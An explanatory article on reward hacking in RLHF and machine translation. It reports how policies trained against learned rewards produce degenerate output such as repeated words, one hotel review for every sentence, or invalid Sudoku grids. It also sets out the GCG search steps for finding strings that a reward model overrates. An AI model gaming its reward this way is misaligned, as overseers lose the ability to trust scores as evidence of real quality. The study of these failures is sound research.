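# How gibberish and repeated tokens earn high scores from reward models

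## What a reward model learns, and what it is never shown

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did much to make chat assistants usable. A recurring fault is that reward models give high scores to some strings that no reader would accept, such as scrambled fragments of several languages or one word repeated.

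In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert lists signs that early chat models had been trained too far. Most are habits of style, such as hedging and apologising too much, but one is an output that repeats the word "Javascript" over and over. Lambert also mentions models that repeat rare words or word fragments because these happen to trigger artefacts of reward-model training. The lecture doesn't name the model behind the "Javascript" output or give the score it received, so the example only illustrates the fault. The lecture also doesn't separate two questions that need separate evidence: whether a reward model gives high scores to such strings, and whether ordinary training ever leads a language model to write them.

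### Tokens, policies and comparisons

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a control mark, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens available to the model. Some entries are special tokens, which serve control purposes such as marking the end of a turn and which seldom or never occur in ordinary text. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, draws one, appends it and starts again. Reinforcement learning treats this as a series of choices, and researchers therefore call the language model in training the policy, written π. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

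π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and a competent policy gives each gibberish response a tiny but nonzero probability.

Human comparisons cover a tiny and unrepresentative part of the space of possible responses, because both responses usually come from a language model that already writes well. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), for example, used 44,000 helpfulness comparisons for some of its reward models, with responses from a model of 52 billion parameters. Annotators judge such responses on accuracy, tone and completeness. They do not choose between a decent answer and two hundred repetitions of "Javascript", presumably because the outcome is obvious and annotation costs money.

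A reward model normally starts as a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design, in which engineers add a small linear layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number. They then train the network on the comparisons, most often for a single pass through the data.

### What the loss fixes

The training rule rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

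P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Each training step computes the gradient of this loss and uses it to move each of the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

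Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and the amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 12 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt, such as a 4. Eisenstein and colleagues had to correct for this before they could combine several reward models, since each model's scores might be shifted by a different constant. They added a small term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

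For degenerate text (output that any reader would reject at sight) a different gap matters more. The loss constrains scores only through the responses that occur in the comparisons. To see what this leaves open, suppose that the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, with weight wₖ on feature fₖ. For a pair whose scores differ by Δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is

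−σ(−Δ) · (fₖ(preferred) − fₖ(rejected))

When neither response in a pair contains a feature, the gradient for that feature's weight is zero, so if the feature is absent from every pair, training never changes that weight.

### A toy reward model

Take a reward model with two features:

r = 4h + 0.3g

Here h is helpfulness, between 0 and 1, and training set its weight to 4. The feature g counts something that no response in the comparisons contains, such as one rare token. Its weight is still 0.3, the value it had before training.

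In every comparison, g = 0, so the score reduces to 4h and the reward model ranks the responses correctly. Comparisons held back for testing come from the same source, so they also have g = 0 and reveal no fault. The best real answer, with h = 1, scores 4. A string with no helpfulness and 40 copies of the rare token scores 12, and 14 copies would have been enough to beat the real answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 8-point lead corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.97% that a person would prefer the gibberish.

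The example shows only that this can happen. The initial weight on g could just as easily have been −0.3. The same string would then score −12, and training would not push a policy to produce it. Real networks also lack a separate weight for each feature, so adjustments that improve the scores of ordinary text also change the scores of strange text. A strange string's score is therefore more an unchecked extrapolation than a leftover from initialisation. Reward models do sometimes extrapolate upwards. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading reward models scored gibberish above reference answers from GPT-5.

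Researchers call inputs unlike the training examples out-of-distribution, and ordinary training can produce them. Most training systems cap the length of a response to save computing time. A response that hits the cap stops mid-sentence and lacks the special token that normally ends a response, where many reward models compute the score. Lambert warns that frequent truncation drives scores out-of-distribution and makes them unpredictable. The remedy is to score only finished responses and penalize the others.

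### Reward models that agree in testing and disagree afterwards

A second toy model, r = 4h − 0.3g, would have the same loss and accuracy as the first on every available comparison, so the comparisons do not determine which of the two a developer gets. This is an example of underspecification, in which a training procedure yields models that perform alike on familiar data but differently elsewhere.

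Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text used. They then turned each of the five into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4% on a summarisation task and 69.2% on the helpfulness data, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

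The reward models agreed less when they scored new outputs. When two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 candidate responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time. Training a policy against one reward model widened the disagreement further, most of all when the policy could move far from its starting point. The disagreement did not disappear in larger models, although the models tested had only 220 million to 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

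Averaging several reward models can cancel random errors on unfamiliar text, as 0.3 and −0.3 cancel in the toy case. On summarisation, outputs chosen by averaging five separately pretrained reward models beat the untuned policy's output on 90% of prompts, compared with 85.3% for a typical single model. But all five models shared some errors, which averaging did not remove. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models may extrapolate wrongly in the same direction on text far from the training data. Their examples of shared errors involve readable text, so they do not establish that reward models also agree about gibberish.

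### Training a policy against the score

RLHF seeks the policy that maximises expected reward minus a charge for change:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The term π_ref is the reference policy, the model from which training started, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

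KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), summed over all responses y.

It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the trained policy always gives one response that the reference policy gave one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1000, or 6.9, and with β = 0.1 the charge is 0.69 points of reward. In this direction the measure charges most heavily for responses that the reference policy hardly ever gives. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 use some form of this KL penalty. The policy that maximises the objective has a simple form:

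π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

With a KL penalty, a string that was very unlikely at the start of training stays unlikely unless its score is high enough to offset the penalty, so the protection depends on how high bad strings can score.

Several algorithms optimise this objective. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one. From each score, it subtracts the group's mean, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. Because GRPO uses the group's mean as a baseline, it doesn't need the extra network that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains to predict rewards.

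Such algorithms learn only from responses that the policy has drawn, so a string it never draws has no effect on training, however high its score would be. A policy that writes fluent English will not produce a particular sequence of 40 rare tokens by chance, but it may get there gradually. In the toy model, each copy of the rare token adds 0.3 points. If one response in a group contains a single stray copy and is otherwise as helpful as the rest, it scores slightly above the mean, and the token becomes a little more likely. Later groups contain responses with two copies, then three, and the policy can reach g = 40 in steps that each raise the score. If the reward model scored the string highly only when all 40 copies were present, the earlier steps would not raise the score. A high-scoring string found by deliberate search is therefore weak evidence about training unless something is also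 known about the scores of the text between it and the policy's usual responses.

### Over-optimisation

The "Javascript" model is an extreme case of over-optimisation, which means raising the reward model's score beyond the point where real quality stops rising. Unlike an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, an over-optimised policy earns high scores even on fresh prompts, but those scores no longer reflect quality.

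The standard picture of the process comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the necessary scale, so a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score. They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

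With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n curve, a is the initial slope and b governs the decline, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

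Gao and colleagues expected the decline to come mainly from out-of-distribution failure. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the comparisons, and the link between proxy and gold score weakens. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps favouring length past the point where it helps. Their set-up could not detect gibberish that fooled both proxy and gold judge, because the gold judge was itself a reward model and would have scored such text as an improvement.

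How far the peak moves with more data is a question that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since taken up. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, their theory has the best achievable gain in true reward growing roughly as

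√min(log M, K)

The experiments tested the part that depends on M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, and log M explained nearly as much (99.0%). Returns diminish steeply under either fit. Increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √log M by about 40%.

In the model that Aouad and colleagues use for their proof, comparisons give no information about a response that was never compared, so the best available estimate of its quality is the average. A trained network instead gives a new response whatever score its weights produce. For a string of random tokens, even the average would be far too high. Their experiments do not test such strings, because every candidate response came from an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

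### Degenerate text and readable exploits

Most published examples of over-optimisation are readable, unlike the "Javascript" output, which nobody would have preferred. Policies write longer answers, flatter the user, overuse lists or open with stock phrases. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts that the training had included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on standard benchmarks, and users who tried it in side-by-side tests preferred it.

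Flattery and length also tend to earn high scores for a different reason than degenerate text does. Both are present in the comparisons, and annotators often favour them, so the weights on these features receive a gradient. The reward model learns a real pattern in the annotators' choices, and the policy carries it to excess. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, treats verbosity and flattery as surface features that correlate with high scores but don't cause success at the task. In the summarisation data of Eisenstein and colleagues, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and RLHF then doubled the length of the policy's summaries. By contrast, the comparisons contain no preference for or against degenerate text.

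In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, which gives no sign that annotators liked lists. After RLHF, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. Although these responses were readable, the preference for lists seems to have come from the reward models' extrapolation rather than from any visible pattern in the human choices.

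## Translation systems that repeated one word or one hotel review

Machine translation provided an early and unusually clear case of training that ended in degenerate text. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained small translation systems to raise automatic quality scores. One system translated hundreds of unrelated sentences as the same hotel review, and another wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. The systems are now dated, since they used a modest version of a network design from 2017, but the experiment remains useful because training produced the bad strings without anyone searching for them.

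Translation researchers call an automatic quality score a metric. A learned metric plays the same role as a reward model and is usually trained on human ratings of translations. Most metrics also receive a reference, a human translation of the same sentence, and measure how well the candidate translation matches it. This comparison should make it hard for a bad translation to score well.

Yan and colleagues compared six translation metrics. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, and BERTScore uses a pretrained network to match the words of the two texts by meaning. BARTScore uses a language model's probabilities. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are networks trained to predict human ratings.

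### Minimum risk training

Each system first learned in the usual way, by raising the probability of human translations. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned it on one metric at a time with minimum risk training, a method that Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, had brought to neural systems. A loss Δ(y, y*) measures how far a candidate y falls short of the reference y*, and is normally the metric with its sign reversed. The risk is the expected loss:

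risk = Σ P(y | x) · Δ(y, y*), summed over candidate translations y

If the loss is minus the reward, minimising the risk maximises the expected reward. The translation system is the policy and the metric is its reward model. Shen and colleagues give an example of three candidate translations with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A system that assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83, because the best candidate now has most of the probability.

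No computer can sum over every possible translation, so Shen and colleagues drew about 100 candidates per sentence and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. Training then favours candidates that beat the sample average, much as GRPO favours responses that beat their group. Yan and colleagues used 12 candidates from beam search, which extends the most probable partial translations at each step. A string could therefore affect training only once the system ranked it among its most likely outputs. The basic objective contained no KL penalty.

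### What the systems wrote

The experiments paired English with German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, using 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs for each language. Training on BLEU, BERTScore, COMET or UniTE stayed broadly stable, although BLEU often fell somewhat when COMET or UniTE was the target. Training on BLEURT or BARTScore was less stable. The table gives the change in the optimised metric at its peak and the change in BLEU at the same point.

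| Direction | Training on BLEURT: BLEURT / BLEU | Training on BARTScore: BARTScore / BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15% / −100% | +92% / −100% |
| English to Chinese | +29% / −97% | +89% / −100% |
| English to Finnish | +2% / −51% | +83% / −100% |
| German to English | +0.4% / −1% | +39% / −99.7% |
| Chinese to English | +2% / −7% | +37% / −98% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% / −4% | +1% / −8% |

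The English-to-German system trained on BLEURT gave the same hotel review as its translation of 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, which came from news articles. It gave another 386 sentences a version that differs only by a capital letter, so the two versions make up 36% of the output. The review praises the hotel's location twice and its staff twice, and contains "hilfehilfsbereit", a garbled form of the German word for "helpful".

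Yan and colleagues then scored the review against references that have nothing to do with hotels. BLEURT gave it 0.8693 with "123" as the correct translation, 0.8970 with "a", and 0.8341 with a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Google Research, which released BLEURT, says the recommended version's scores run roughly from 0 for random output to 1 for a perfect translation. Real translations scored lower than the review in English-to-German news tests by Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021). Using what appears to be the same version, they found in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* that human translations averaged 0.756 and ordinary machine output 0.716. A reference as short as "123" is unusual input, but the sunshine sentence is not, and the 15% rise came from ordinary news references.

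The German-to-English system trained on BARTScore produced strings of "Mallorca!". Its two most frequent outputs appeared 141 and 137 times and differed only in punctuation and the number of repetitions.

### Familiar text in the wrong place

Yan and colleagues point to the training corpora to explain the hotel review. The English–German corpus contains many very similar hotel reviews, and the remark that the room was clean and comfortable recurs in them almost word for word. Sentences this frequent become easy for a translation system to produce, regardless of the source text. Once they appeared among the 12 candidates, BLEURT's high scores made them even more likely. The corpus helps explain why the system learned to produce the review, but not why BLEURT scored it so highly. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's own training data, which also come from translation corpora, have a similar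 bias. This is a conjecture, because they did not retrain BLEURT on balanced data.

BLEURT failed even though its training data included similar errors. Praise for a hotel is ordinary text, and it was absurd here only as the translation of an unrelated sentence. Freitag and colleagues report that BLEURT's developers had added random sentence pairs to the training data so that it would score very bad translations more accurately. A page of technical notes, *BLEURT Checkpoints*, lists about 160,000 synthetic examples alongside 430,000 pairs with human ratings, and describes some of the synthetic examples as "catastrophic" pairs built from randomly sampled tokens.

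Random mismatches probably teach a network to reject typical mismatches. Training a policy against the network then favors mismatches that the network fails to reject, and the policy needs only one that works for every source sentence. Subject matter may also have contributed, since the human ratings were mostly of translated news. Google Research's *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* had warned in 2020 that a metric trained directly on human ratings was likely to lose accuracy on text from another domain.

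BLEURT did much less harm when researchers used it only to choose among translations. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from an ordinary system and kept the one with the highest average BLEURT score against the others. Professional translators then marked the errors, counting 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. The average error score was 2.03 for the system's usual output and 1.66 for the selected translations. Human translations had an error score of 0.39, yet they received a lower BLEURT score than the selected translations, 0.756 against 0.790. BLEURT was already overrating the translations it selected, but selection still improved quality because the researchers did not update the system, so the candidates were still attempts at translation.

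### Why likelihood rewards repetition

"Mallorca!" has a different explanation, because BARTScore involves no human ratings. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, start from the idea that a pretrained language model will find a good text easy to generate from its source or reference. The score of a text y, given another text x, is a weighted sum of log probabilities:

BARTScore = Σ wₜ · log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), summed over the tokens t of y

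Yuan and colleagues weight all tokens equally. If the weights add up to one, the score is the average log probability per token. The highest possible score is zero, which a text gets only if the model can predict every token with certainty.

Repetition comes close to that ceiling because, after a few copies, language models continue a repeated pattern with high confidence. As an invented example, suppose that a model gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.3. The average log probability is then −1.20. In a string of 20 identical tokens, suppose that the model gives the first token a probability of only 0.001 and each of the others 0.95. The average is then −0.39, which is much higher, and more copies would raise it further.

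The results in the table fit this account. For translation out of English, Yan and colleagues scored candidates only by the probability of the translation given the source, and training raised the score 83% to 92% of the way to zero. For translation into English, they averaged the probability of the candidate given the reference with the probability of the reference given the candidate. Repetition does not raise the second probability, and where training collapsed, the score rose only 37% to 39% of the way to zero. A variant that used only the second probability failed differently, because training found suffixes that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

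The assumption that good text is easy to predict also fails for ordinary sentences. Freitag and colleagues give the example of a German report that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", an idiom for something that was bound to happen. A translation system's literal version, "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", had a log probability of −2.82, while a correct human translation using the word "predictably" had −18.1. Across the English-to-German test set, the log probability averaged −38.0 for human translations and −11.5 for the system's output, although the human translations' error score was about a fifth of the system's. These probabilities come from a translation system, not BARTScore's model, but a score built on likelihood also favors the obvious wording.

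### Holding the system to the words

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies, both meant to make individual words count. One mixes minimum risk training with the ordinary translation loss, which rewards the system for predicting each word of the human reference:

loss = λ · (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) · (ordinary loss)

With λ at 0.6 or 0.4, English-to-German training on BLEURT no longer collapsed. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose while the other metrics held steady. Stopping training before the collapse raised those three more but lowered BLEU and BERTScore somewhat.

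Training on two metrics together, BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, avoided the collapse. The pair with COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. To check for repeated output, Yan and colleagues computed the entropy of the translations, a measure of their variety. If all 3,003 test translations differ, the entropy is log₂ 3003, or 11.55 bits. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, the same as about 96 sentences used equally often. Training on either pair gave the full 11.55 bits.

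As with ensembles of reward models, combining metrics helps only where their errors differ. The evidence that the pairs worked also comes from other automatic metrics, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a defect that all the metrics share.

The problem has persisted beyond the small systems of 2023. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train large language models to translate, with rewards from MetricX, a metric that can score a translation without a reference. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained on that score alone, the share of its output in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%, despite a small KL penalty. Most of that output was presumably still readable. A half-billion-parameter model instead wrote every translation twice. MetricX can also take a reference in the same input, so it apparently treated the second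 copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly. The larger models did not do this.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward by giving any output in the wrong language the lowest possible score and by adding a term that rewards word-by-word matches between source and translation. Wrong-language output from the 8-billion-parameter model fell to 4.44%. Increasing the weight on word matching from 0 to 20 raised a BLEU-type score from 12.9 to 19.7 but made the MetricX score slightly worse. Human annotators comparing English-to-Kannada translations preferred the repaired model's to the original model's in 51% of cases and rated them equal in 39%.

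### Three causes of reward gaming

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) explains more generally how a learned reward comes to favour bad text. It distinguishes annotation errors, biased selection of examples or annotators, and gaps in coverage. Errors and biased selection both create a spurious correlation between an irrelevant feature and high ratings. A coverage gap leaves the reward undetermined for the text it misses.

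Pang and colleagues used Sudoku to isolate annotation errors, because a program can check every answer. The policy was given the first part of a grid and had to complete it, and the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the completed grid was to be valid. Of the million grids used to train and test the classifier, 500 were invalid grids labelled as valid, and these were the only ones that ended in 7. The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, while the average reward exceeded 0.8.

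Biased selection appeared in a translation experiment that gave a reward for each token. Experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses in the rated translations as free of error, and after training, the system put an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its output. In other runs, the system inserted the word "conduct" into sentences where it made no sense.

The hotel review is hard to place in this scheme. Over-represented reviews suggest biased selection, but they explain the policy's habits better than they explain BLEURT's score. The random pairs in BLEURT's training data also make a simple coverage gap less likely. "Mallorca!" does not fit the scheme because BARTScore was not trained on annotators' judgments.

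To study coverage gaps, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on 400,000 Sudoku grids that all ended in 1. It was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids of the same kind. It accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. A policy trained with this classifier as its reward model earned an average reward above 0.8, although fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

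A summarisation experiment produced near-empty responses in the same way. The reward model scored how faithful each summary was to its articles. After training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer. The high reward makes some sense, because an almost empty summary contains nothing false. But the shortest summary in the reward model's training data had seven tokens, so no annotator had approved one that short.

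BLEURT's training data also included few repetitive translations. In only 58 of its 247,157 rated translations were over 40% of the three-token sequences repeats. Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English system on a compressed version of BLEURT. For long source sentences, translations above that 40% mark averaged 42.7 points and those with less than 20% repetition averaged 42.3, so the reward did not discourage repetition. Output for long sentences grew more repetitive as training went on, even with a large KL penalty. The average BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, which alone would have suggested that the system was improving.

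## Scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary

Training a policy exposes only the bad strings that the policy happens to reach. For very short responses, researchers can instead score all of them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored each token in the vocabulary as the complete response.

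The ten models came from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. Nine were in the top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The largest had 27 billion. Six started as versions of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and four as Gemma 2, Google's equivalent, with about 256,000. Scoring every token as a response to a single prompt therefore meant computing about 1.8 million scores across the ten models. The vocabularies contain words and word fragments in many languages, as well as pieces of computer code, emoji, runs of whitespace and control tokens. Many of the responses were therefore junk that annotators had presumably never seen as an answer to such a question.

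### The best and worst single tokens

The table gives results for two models from the same developer. The means and standard deviations cover only tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share.

| | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | "freedom" 3.36 | "LOVE" 4.59 |
| Near the top | "LIFE" 3.20, ".life" 3.00 | "felicity" 4.47, "sonder" 4.22 |
| Mean | −6.78 | −5.28 |
| Standard deviation | 1.61 | 1.40 |
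| Near the bottom | "_headers" −10.75, "homosexuals" −11.31 | "ransomware" −9.38, "Hitler" −9.56 |
| Lowest | ".assertFalse" −11.44 | "raping" −9.63 |

Most tokens score low, and a few score high. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scores 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, while ".assertFalse", a fragment of testing code, scores only 2.9 below it. Skewness, the average of ((r − mean) / standard deviation)³, measures this asymmetry and is positive when the longer tail is on the high side. It was positive for all ten models, ranging from 0.07, which is almost symmetrical, to 1.76.

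Reward models therefore do not reward junk by default, at least when scoring single tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 10-point lead of "freedom" over the average token means a predicted 99.996% chance that "freedom" is preferred. In the earlier toy model, the untrained weight on a rare token was as likely to be positive as negative. Real reward models seem to do better than chance, probably because they start as language models and can already distinguish a plausible answer from a scrap of code.

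There are exceptions. GRM-Llama3-8B, from the same developer, gave its second-highest score to the end-of-text control token, which on its own is in effect a blank response. The code fragment ".Nullable" came sixth, ahead of "happiness", and "InterruptedException" came twentieth. These are a handful of tokens among 128,000, but one high-scoring string is enough for a policy to exploit. A policy is also much more likely to find by chance the response of stopping at once than a particular sequence of 40 rare tokens. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores, so it is unknown whether one would learn to stop at once.

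GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crime, ranking them below code fragments. Both models in the table also gave very low scores to ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data. If so, the models learned those low scores from comparisons, like the high scores for flattery. The score of ".assertFalse" as the greatest thing ever is more likely an extrapolation.

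A second prompt asked for the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly as both the best and the worst thing, but a few scored well as both. Most of these were sensible evasions, such as "depends" and "subjective", but GRM-Llama3-8B's highest combined scores also went to "recursion", "Belgium" and "shouldBe". Like BLEURT's hotel review, these three tokens seem to score well whatever the question, though they were tested on only two.

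### Disagreement and the influence of the base model

The ten models ranked tokens in broadly similar but far from identical ways. Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of items:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. In a further test, reward models ranked about 7,500 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means they ordered roughly 78% of pairs the same way. The average τ between a reward model and the votes of visitors to a ranking website was 0.29. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for GRM-Llama3-8B, and the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another model.

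Some of the disagreement comes from the base model, the language model from which a reward model starts. The same developer trained both models in the table on the same comparison data, but one ranked "freedom" first and the other ranked "LOVE" first. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reports that the choice between Llama and Gemma as the base model accounts for 27% of the variance in how the ten models' token rankings differ. In the original analysis, the base model's influence was small but still present after accounting for the models' positions on RewardBench.

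In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues also tested the base model's influence directly by training one reward model from a Llama model and one from a Gemma model, with the same 77,000 comparisons and settings. They scored the whole vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. At first the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement much higher than the Gemma version did, while the Gemma version favoured words about relationships. The gap narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then held steady until training ended at step 9,578. In other runs, training on about 100,000 comparisons or more largely removed the difference between the Llama and Gemma versions, but both still differed from a reward model built on Qwen, a third base model. Unlike the toy model's untrained weight, these scores changed during training, but often not enough to remove the base model's influence.

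Junk tokens did get extreme scores in one part of the follow-up, which used a different kind of reward. Any two language models define an implicit reward, because the formula for the optimal policy can be turned around:

r(x, y) = β · log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

Training π₁ on this reward would turn it into π₂. Suppose a word rises from a probability of 10% under π₁ to 50% under π₂, which gives it a log ratio of 1.6. A junk token that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, although both models would almost never write it. Christian and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which reduces the junk token's score to almost nothing. With that correction, a comparison of Gemma with Llama again put "Freedom" at the top and "Love" next to the bottom.

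### A bias towards common words

Christian and colleagues also tested whether common English words score higher than rare ones, using word frequencies from a large corpus of British English. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant bias towards common words, before and after controlling for whether a word's tone is positive or negative.

| Question | Before | After |
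|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The adjustment matters because positive words are more common in English and are also better answers to a question about the best thing. It removed most of the significant results for "best", so the evidence for the bias is strong for "worst" but much weaker for the positive questions. Christian and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words in general. They compare it to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have seen often.

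Such a bias would make common words, which the reference policy already favours, even more likely. Under the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, a hypothetical bonus of 0.2 points would multiply a common word's odds by e², or about 7.4. The result would probably be bland text, and Christian and colleagues raise the possibility that the bias contributes to the generic style of chat assistants. The bias might also increase the reward for repeating a common word, but single-token scores cannot show whether it does.

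The regression suggests that strings built from rare tokens should score badly on average, but training exploits exceptions. This is consistent with Lambert's remark that some models repeated rare words because these triggered artefacts of reward-model training. One exception is "sonder", a word coined in 2012, which was among the top ten tokens for GRM-Gemma2-2B. The frequency data cover only English words, so they don't apply to code fragments or control tokens.

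### Searching for longer strings

Scoring every possible response is impractical beyond one token. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token responses and 17 quadrillion three-token responses. To search these longer responses, Christian and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find text that makes chat models ignore their safety training.

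The method needs to know how the score would change if a different token stood at a given position. A gradient answers such questions for quantities that vary smoothly, but tokens are discrete. *ADAPT* (2026), which applies GCG to the study of language models' internal features, explains the way round this. Each token can be written as a row of numbers, one for each vocabulary entry, with a 1 for the token present and 0 everywhere else. The network's first operation is then a multiplication, and it becomes possible to compute a gradient for every entry. If g(i, v) is the gradient of the loss for vocabulary entry v at position i, replacing token a with token b changes the loss by approximately

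g(i, b) − g(i, a)

When the aim is a high reward, the loss falls as the reward rises. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with a string of the desired length, such as a row of x's, and compute its loss.
2. Compute the gradient for every position and every vocabulary entry. For 20 positions and 256,000 tokens, one backward pass through the network gives estimates for about 5 million possible swaps.
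3. Shortlist the swaps with the most promising gradients and draw a random batch from the shortlist.
4. Run the reward model on each string in the batch to get its actual score.
5. Keep the best string and return to step 2.

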